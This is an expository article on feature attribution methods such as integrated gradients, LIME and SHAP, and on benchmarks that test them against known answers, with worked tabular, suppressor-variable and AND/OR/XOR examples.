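# Ground-truth attribution benchmarks for tabular and text models

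## Feature attribution and the reason to test it against known answers

Feature attribution is a technique for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. The features are the columns in a table, and the words in a text or the word fragments (tokens) that a language model splits them into. People who work on text often call the scores input salience.

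Suppose a lender scores applicants with the weighted sum 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt − 0.5 × past bankruptcies, with income and debt in thousands. Here is one applicant's row with an attribution under it.

| | Income | Debt | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Column mean | 50 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Attribution | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

Each attribution is the weight times the applicant's difference from the column mean. The bankruptcy lowered the score the most. The three attributions add up to −0.55, which is the gap between this applicant's score (0.10) and an average applicant's (0.65).

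That result depends on the choice of baseline, the input that stands for "feature absent". Here the baseline is the column means. With a baseline of all zeros, the same model and row give +1.20 for income, −0.60 for debt and −0.50 for the bankruptcy, so income now matters most and debt outweighs the bankruptcy. Both lists are correct, and they differ because they compare the applicant with different baselines.

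Nobody needs an attribution method for a model this simple, but a neural network has no such weights to read off. If a sentiment classifier is given the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot drags", most people would accept an attribution that gives "superb" a high positive score, "drags" a negative one and "the" a score near zero, whether or not the classifier used those words.

### The methods that recur

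Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ with $d$ features, and $x'$ for the baseline.

The **gradient** method scores feature $i$ by $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A text model represents each token as a vector of numbers (its embedding), so the gradient for a token is also a vector. The user has to reduce this vector to a single score, for example by taking its length (the L2 norm) or the mean of its entries.

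**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, as one would multiply a value by its coefficient in a linear model. For a token, it is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

Both scores can vanish when they should not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network that in effect computes $\min(x, 1)$. Going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the single feature is responsible for all of it, yet the function is flat at 2 and the gradient there is zero. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

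$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the feature correctly gets 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. Others who apply the method to text prefer an average embedding or a mask token. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms.

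**LIME** needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model as a black box. They delete random subsets of words from the sentence, record the model's output on each damaged copy $z$, and fit a small linear model $g$ to those outputs:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros (not a baseline) that records which words remain in a copy. The distance $D$ is used to give more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits the number of words in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

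**SHAP** comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let $N$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a group $S$ of features already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

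An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, and showed that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values with a particular set of weights. Their Kernel SHAP runs that regression on a sample of subsets. To fill in the unknown features, it usually assumes that they are independent of the known ones, but this is seldom true in a loan table. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times its value's distance from the mean, which matches the row of attributions in the table above.

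### Disagreement, and what a good attribution would be

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of these methods to one film-review sentence and one sentiment classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model. The gradient's L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated particular names with good or bad reviews could not have told from these scores whether the sentence supported that suspicion.

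Some of the disagreement may arise because some methods give signed scores and others don't. A norm is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against the prediction can rank at the top by norm and at the bottom by signed score. But integrated gradients gave a different ranking from the other signed methods.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees were concerned about differences in the top features, their order and their signs, but not in the raw values, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable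 between methods. A follow-up survey asked 24 data scientists how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either used a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the output evenly, because whichever feature is added second raises it from 0 to 1. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This seems right for cases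 like the minimum, where both features matter and the methods differ on how much credit each gets, but it is much less convincing when one method gives its top score to a feature the model does not use.

Calling that second case an error requires a standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two that are often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A judge who gets a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a prediction of reoffending may be worse off than one who gets no explanation, because the first judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

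Better decisions by users also don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They argue that human judgement should be kept out of tests of faithfulness because people cannot recognise a faithful explanation: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation is an approximation, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

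### From convincing heatmaps to known answers

Checking an attribution requires knowing what the model relied on, so researchers set up cases where this is known. The idea is older than most of the methods above. Cortez and Embrechts (2013), in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models*, tested measures of input importance on ten synthetic datasets. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they ran a similar test on text. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction could depend on more than ten words, identified those words from the model, and counted how many LIME recovered. LIME found over 90% of them on average. A rival procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

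For some years, few researchers ran such tests. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of could distinguish between a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and the side effects of feeding the model damaged inputs, so they turned to axioms. Many others judged attribution methods by eye, using heatmaps that highlight the high-scoring pixels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) showed that looking at a heatmap is a poor way to judge it. They took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when its weights are randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, did not change at all. With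 integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs scrambled almost immediately, but viewers could still see the outline of the bird in the photograph. The team got similar results when they retrained networks on shuffled labels, and they pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces much the same images. The plain gradient passed both checks.

Conclusions about particular methods are less certain than the warning against judging explanations by their visual appeal. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-randomising test depend on the images used. It also found that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label.

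A second Google Brain test addressed the damaged-input problem. The usual procedure blanks out the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures the fall in accuracy, but accuracy may fall just because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore blanked the pixels in the training images as well and trained a new network from scratch, which they called remove-and-retrain. A standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 76.68% on intact images. With a random 90% of pixels blanked, it scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it.

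By this measure, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than chance.

Hooker and colleagues used data with a known answer to show that retraining was needed. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked them in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed three quarters of the features and began removing the informative ones.

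Remove-and-retrain has a weakness as a test of faithfulness because the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explained. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, a method can correctly identify the pixels that the first network used, but the retrained network will still perform well without them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the measure favours blurry maps. This may partly explain the success of the two winners, which tended to blank out whole objects.

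Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoided retraining and guesswork by making the images themselves. For their benchmark, BAM, they made 100,000 images by pasting one of ten kinds of object (such as a dog or a backpack) into one of ten kinds of scene (such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest). They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog's pixels must matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, even though their exact importance to either is unknown. Yang and Kim checked this by testing both classifiers on scenes without the pasted objects. The object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene classifier's went from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound attribution method should therefore give the dog a higher score for the object classifier than for the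 scene classifier.

Guided backpropagation gave it nearly the same score under both classifiers. Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, distinguished the classifiers best among the methods that produce heatmaps. In another test, the authors added a dog-like patch that they had tuned to leave the classifier's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the patch a much higher score than the pixels it covered, in over 80% of the images. The plain gradient did well on the patch test but poorly on the comparison of classifiers, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure even when the importance is known in advance. The design detects only one kind of error, a high score for something unimportant.

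Tables and text have no regions to paste into, so researchers get their known answers in four other ways. One is to generate the data from a formula. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for instance, includes a synthetic table of 5,000 rows and 20 columns in which only the first five columns affect the label, and the formula gives each column's correct share of the attribution. But the model may learn something other than the formula, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) criticises several earlier tabular benchmarks for defining the answer without reference to the model.

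Another way to get a known answer is to build the model by hand, setting its weights so that its rule is known for certain, but such models differ greatly from the ones people use. A third is to plant a token in real text that gives away the label and confirm that the trained model relies on it, as Bastings and colleagues did. The last is to ask people to mark the words that justify a label and use these marks, known as rationales, as the reference. Only this last method works on unaltered text with ordinary models, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject it as a test of faithfulness because a model can reach the right label from words that no annotator would mark.

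## What generated the labels and what the model uses

Anyone who generates a dataset from a formula knows which features determine the labels. These features are the ground truth of the data. An attribution method, however, explains a trained model, and the ground truth of the model is the set of features it uses. Many benchmarks compare a method's scores with the ground truth of the data and draw conclusions about the ground truth of the model. This is valid only when the two are the same. They can differ because a model can work without the features that determine the labels or rely on features unrelated to the labels.

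### When the model uses a stand-in

Suppose a loan table lists each applicant's monthly income (A) and monthly debt payments (B), and then the same two quantities per year (C and D). A formula labels the applicants from A and B alone. Since C is always 12 times A, a linear model can move weight from A to C without changing any prediction, so the split depends on the training procedure. People often train linear models with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This shifts weight towards columns with larger numbers, which need smaller weights to make the same contribution. If income should contribute 1 × A in total, the penalty is smallest with a weight of 1/145 on A and 12/145 on C. C then supplies 144/145 of the income contribution, over 99%, and D supplies the same share of the debt contribution.

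A faithful attribution gives nearly all the credit to C and D. A benchmark whose reference answer is "A and B" scores that attribution as wrong on both features, and gives a perfect score to a procedure that ignores the model and reads the answer from the labelling formula. If the modeller had first rescaled the columns to a common range, the weights would have split evenly, and half the credit would still have gone to C and D. Real columns are seldom exact copies, but strongly correlated columns cause the same problem, which cannot be detected from the model's accuracy.

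The problem was acute for graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation identifies the part of the graph that led to a prediction. The usual test plants a small motif, such as a house shape, in a random graph, labels the graph according to the motif, and checks whether the explanation identifies it. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected that the network may predict the label without using the motif.

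*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises their reasons. Suppose one motif marks class 0 and another marks class 1. A network can predict class 0 by default and detect only the second motif, so an explainer will not find the first. A network may also recognise a motif from one part of it, in which case the explanation should not be expected to contain the whole motif. Other tests are too easy, because a list of a node's nearest neighbours may recover the motif without using the network. And if the network performs badly at its task, a missed motif may be due to the network rather than the explainer.

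The first of these pitfalls also applies to text. A sentiment classifier could answer "negative" unless it finds praise. No word in a negative review would then cause the classifier's answer, though an annotator could mark several words as evidence for it.

Faber and colleagues still preferred synthetic data with known answers to deleting parts of the input. If either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, deleting one does not change the prediction, even though the network uses it. They built three datasets, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid the pitfalls. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, two methods designed for graphs, did poorly on them. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a later benchmark paper, accepts the criticism and calls it incorrect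 to judge an explanation by a reference on which the network does not rely.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. They trained an image classifier to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays and explained its outputs with Grad-CAM. As ground truth, they used masks that radiologists had drawn around the diseased areas. They then fine-tuned two versions of the network, one with a penalty that moved its Grad-CAM maps into the masks and one with a penalty that moved them out. In the table, AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the map's highest point falls inside the mask.

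| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Tuned into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Tuned out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Tuned out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the second condition, Grad-CAM looks excellent on one network and useless on another that diagnoses equally well. The hit rate therefore measures the model and method together, and it would be a mistake to publish it as a score for Grad-CAM alone.

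The experiment does not show which of these maps were faithful. The penalty acts on the map, so the tuned network may have learned to use different tissue, or to produce a different map while using the same tissue. The effect also varies with the attribution method. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the tuning with three architectures and four other attribution methods, and compared the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside the mask. The gap between the two versions reached 0.24 for SmoothGrad on one architecture and stayed near zero for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network's layers. In several of these pairs the two versions also differed in accuracy, which makes them harder to interpret than the Grad-CAM comparison.

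Some graph networks output an explanation along with each label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can be as accurate as possible while its explanations are unrelated to how it infers the labels.

### When the model needs an unrelated feature

In the second case, the model relies on a feature that carries no information about the label. Let the label be a signal of +1 or −1. One instrument measures the signal plus some noise, $x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}$, and a second measures only that same noise, $x_2 = \text{noise}$. If the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, there are four equally likely combinations of signal and noise, one in each row. The last two columns give the integrated gradients scores for the model $x_1 - x_2$ with a baseline of zeros.

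| Signal (label) | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

A model with only $x_2$ is right half the time, no better than chance. A model with only $x_1$ is always right in the first and last rows and right half the time in the other two, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A model that uses the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is always right because the subtraction cancels the noise. Yet in the two middle rows, the attribution assigns the whole output to $x_2$, which is statistically independent of the label. Shapley values with the same baseline give identical attributions because the model is linear.

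Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a blood marker indicates a disease, the marker's normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex has a high attribution may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor for the disease.

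This group, led by Stefan Haufe in Berlin, counts credit to $x_2$ as an error. Its criterion is that a feature may count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label:

$$\mathcal{F}^{+}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d \mid X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

In the example, this set contains only $x_1$, while the set of features that influence the model contains both.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, gives an exact formula for the suppressor's weight. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best possible classifier puts a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ on the suppressor $x_2$ for each unit of weight on the informative feature $x_1$. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's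 weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's in magnitude, so looking only at the top-ranked feature would still select the suppressor.

The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all credit $x_2$ whenever the correlation is not zero. A version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features also credits $x_2$, with a score that changes with the value of $x_1$. Many researchers measure faithfulness by removing or shuffling a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy, and these tests credit $x_2$ as well.

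Some methods do give $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. The linear activation pattern, for example, scores a feature by the covariance between its values and the model's output. In the table above, the output equals the signal, which is independent of the noise, so the covariance for $x_2$ is zero.

In 2021, the group had already tested how much this matters with more features. Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels (64 features), each a weighted sum of a signal pattern, a distractor pattern and random noise. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor the upper left and upper right. Only the signal depended on the class, so they counted any credit given to the right half of the image as an error. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, whose accuracy rose from chance to near-perfect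 as the signal grew stronger.

Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random signal pixel above a random other pixel, where 0.5 is chance. LIME and two methods that shuffle features levelled off around 0.6, even with classifiers that were almost always right. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods scored nearly 1 when the signal was strongest. The shuffling methods and relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

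A second measure counted how many of the pixels with very high scores were signal pixels. It was designed to be lenient about signal pixels that a method left out, since a model may not use all of them. The ranking of methods was similar.

The winning methods have an advantage here because they use the covariances of the training data, and the test is about the training data. Two of them, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, are supposed to explain individual predictions, but their maps for a single image hardly resembled that image and closely matched their maps for the whole dataset. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

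*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to non-linear image problems, where the position of a tetromino (a shape made of four squares, as in Tetris) determines the correct attribution. It also describes crediting a pure suppressor as undesirable.

By contrast, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that an explanation must be true to the model rather than to the process that generated the data. By that standard, the scores in the table are correct, because setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the model, which was always right before, unable to determine the labels of the two middle rows.

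Wilming and colleagues concede that a feature's influence on the output may be worth knowing, for instance when debugging. But they argue that no analysis of the model alone is enough, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot vary independently in the data. A method that changes one and holds the other fixed will evaluate the model at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$, where it returns 3, a value it never produces on real inputs.

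That is a fair objection to how some methods compute their scores, but it doesn't make $x_2$ irrelevant to the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further and argues that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing variation related to sex from other features. But a model that does this is still using sex in the ordinary sense of the word. If changing the recorded sex changes the diagnosis, an auditor needs to know, and an attribution that gave sex a score of zero would be misleading.

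The statistical criterion also has problems as a general definition of importance. In the loan table, C and D are associated with the label as strongly as A and B, so the criterion permits credit to all four columns, while a reference taken from the formula permits credit to only two. The criterion can also exclude too much when features interact. If the label records whether two fair coin tosses match, each coin alone is independent of the label, so neither counts as important, although together they determine it completely. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information may lie in the dependencies between features and leave such cases to later work.

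$x_2$ therefore belongs in the reference for a faithfulness benchmark. The criterion suits a different user, such as a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. Wilming and colleagues suggest that one might report the overlap between the features a method picks and those associated with the label. In the medical example, this would keep the marker and drop sex, which would help the clinician but not the auditor.

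### The blame problem

If an attribution method scores low against a known answer, either the method described the model incorrectly or the model did not learn what the test's designer intended. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and finds it in nearly every kind of evaluation, including deletion tests and comparisons with human reasoning. It also affects tests on synthetic data, because it is hard to prove that a trained model has learned the formula that generated the labels.

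Akhavan Rahnama exempts only tests on models simple enough to read. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of a class are a sum of terms, one for each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(y=c \mid x)}{P(y\neq c \mid x)} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Each term $w_i x_i$ can serve as the reference score for its feature. This is better than using the weights themselves, as some benchmarks do, because the weights are the same for every row and a local explanation should vary with the row.

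As Akhavan Rahnama admits, the exemption has a drawback, because people need attribution methods for models they cannot read, and success on a logistic regression does not guarantee success on a deep network. The exemption also doesn't settle the dispute over suppressors. For the model $x_1 - x_2$, the terms are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, so this reference credits the suppressor $x_2$ by construction, and the Berlin group would reject it.

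Benchmark designers have three ways to keep a known answer while reducing the risk of blaming an attribution method when the model uses features other than those that generated the labels. They can test whether the model learned the intended rule, using inputs where that rule and its likely substitutes give different answers, as researchers do with tokens planted in text. They can make the features independent of one another, as in the synthetic clusters of the OpenXAI benchmark suite, so that the model can't substitute one feature for another or use one to cancel noise in another. The third option is to build the model by hand instead of training it.

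### Doing without a reference answer

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating explanations without a ground-truth reference. They want a quality score that depends on the row and the model, but not on the model's behavior on artificial inputs unlike the real data. Their measure, AXE, is based on the idea that a good explanation names the features that can be used to predict the model's output.

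For each row, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions. It then finds the $k$ rows in the dataset most similar on those features alone and takes a vote among the model's outputs for them. The score is the share of rows for which the vote matches the model's output for that row. The user can choose $n$ or combine the results for all values of $n$.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks the first feature top, the point's neighbours on that feature all have output 1, and the vote is correct. If it ranks the second feature top, the neighbours come equally from the two upper clusters, so half of them have output 0 and the vote is no better than chance. An alternative measure, PGI, is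 the change in output when the top-ranked feature is nudged. It is zero for both explanations until the nudges are large enough to cross the boundary at 0, and nudges of that size are more likely to produce points unlike any in the data.

Rawal and colleagues' main test concerns fairwashing, the use of an explanation to hide discrimination. A known attack produces models that use sex or race to make decisions but cause LIME or SHAP to highlight a harmless "foil" feature instead. They built ten such cases from one credit dataset and two criminal-justice datasets, and compared explanations that highlighted the protected attribute with ones that highlighted a foil.

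AXE ranked the true explanation higher in all ten cases. PGI failed to do so in three, and PGU, its counterpart for low-ranked features, failed in seven. In further comparisons on OpenXAI's datasets, PGI and PGU ranked random explanations surprisingly high. AXE's results varied little with the number of neighbours.

The fairwashing test has a known answer because Rawal and colleagues knew which attribute each model used. The true explanations scored between 0.96 and 1.00, but the foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77, and on one dataset other irrelevant features reached 0.79. AXE can therefore rank two explanations of the same model, but a score of 0.75 is hard to interpret on its own. AXE also ignores signs, so an explanation gets the same score if every sign is reversed, even though the reversed version would wrongly show that the bankruptcy had helped a rejected applicant.

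A deeper weakness is that AXE, by definition, measures whether a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do without the model using it. In the loan table, a row's neighbours by monthly income are also its neighbours by annual income, so AXE cannot distinguish an explanation that names A from one that names C. AXE also gives a low score to an explanation that puts a suppressor first. In the model $x_1 - x_2$, the model needs $x_2$, but $x_2$ alone predicts the output no better than chance. The foils in the fairwashing test were easy to detect because they predicted the output less well than the protected attribute did. If a lender's model used race to make decisions and the explanation named a postcode that tracked race almost perfectly, AXE would give that explanation a score close to the maximum.

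## Sharing credit among discrete and interacting features

In a known-answer test for images, the correct answer can usually be given as a region. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into a scene, so they knew which pixels belonged to the dog. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a package of small tests for attribution methods, places shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. Its reference is a mask covering the object and a three-pixel border, and the score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the mask. Neighbouring pixels form one object, so nobody has to decide how much credit each pixel deserves, and a map that is patchy within the object can still score well.

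When a benchmark needs amounts of credit, the object's parts are natural units for assigning them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use silhouettes of synthetic birds made of six parts. They erase a part, such as the wings, and assign the resulting fall in the model's output to every pixel of that part. For tables, they drop the one of their three scores that compares important locations with randomly drawn ones, because columns have no spatial structure.

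The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so crediting the column next to the correct one is no better than crediting any other wrong column. Tokens are ordered but discrete. A pixel halfway between black and white is grey, but the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" is not a word. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly in their text test because its path runs through such points.

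Credit is harder to assign when features matter only jointly. In "not bad", neither word conveys mild praise without the other, yet a reference attribution for a sentence or a table often has to give each feature its own share. The pixels of a dog also work jointly, but an image mask marks them as a group without dividing the credit among them.

### AND, OR and XOR

The smallest examples have two yes/no features, coded 1 and 0. AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. The input here is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

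| Rule | Output at (0,0) | at (1,0) | at (0,1) | at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablation sets one feature to 0 and records how far the output falls. For AND, the output falls from 1 to 0 when either feature is set to 0, so the scores are (1,1). For OR, the remaining feature keeps the output at 1, so the scores are (0,0). For XOR, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores are (−1,−1). None of these pairs adds up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is 1 for AND and OR and 0 for XOR.

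The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. With AND, a feature contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is ½. With OR, it contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages ½. With XOR, it adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its average is 0.

Gradients need a function that is defined between the four corners. The usual choice is the multilinear extension, the only polynomial that matches the rule at the corners and has no variable raised to a power above one. Sarpong and Commey credit its use in game theory to Guillermo Owen. For the three rules it gives

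$$\text{AND} = x_1x_2, \qquad \text{OR} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2, \qquad \text{XOR} = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

The slopes with respect to $x_1$ are $x_2$, $1 - x_2$ and $1 - 2x_2$. At (1,1) they equal 1, 0 and −1. Integrated gradients averages the same slopes along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), where both features equal $\alpha$:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

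| Rule | Ablation | Gradient | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| OR | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| XOR | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The gradient matches ablation because a multilinear function is linear in each variable. Integrated gradients matches the Shapley value for any number of yes/no features. For a product of $m$ features, integrated gradients gives each feature $\int_0^1 \alpha^{m-1}d\alpha = 1/m$, the same equal share as the Shapley value. Every multilinear function is a weighted sum of such products, and both methods add up the products' attributions using the same weights.

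The match can fail with a different extension. The function $x_1^2x_2$ also computes AND at the four corners, but its gradient at (1,1) is (2,1), and integrated gradients gives (⅔,⅓). A trained network has its own extension, and training on zeros and ones does little to constrain its output between those values. Ablation and Shapley values with this baseline are unaffected because they use only the corners.

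The baseline affects all of these methods except the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey take $x_1x_2$ at (1,1) and move the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0). Integrated gradients then gives (0,1), since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Some users prefer a background distribution to a single baseline. If an absent feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output for XOR is ½ with no feature known, ½ with one known, and 0 with both known. Each feature contributes 0 if it comes first and −½ if it comes second, so the Shapley values become (−¼,−¼). The same background gives ⅜ per feature for AND and ⅛ for OR, whereas the zero baseline gives both rules the same attributions.

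The four outputs of each rule and the result of any particular ablation are facts. All three rules also use both features symmetrically. If the table had a third column that the rule does not use, all the methods above would give it zero, and a method that gave it credit would be wrong whatever the baseline. How much credit each of the two features gets is a matter of convention. It depends on the baseline, on whether a method measures only the last step or averages over orders, and, for gradients, on the shape of the function between the corners. A benchmark that requires both XOR features to outrank the unused column will therefore mark a correct Shapley calculation as wrong, because that calculation gives all three columns zero.

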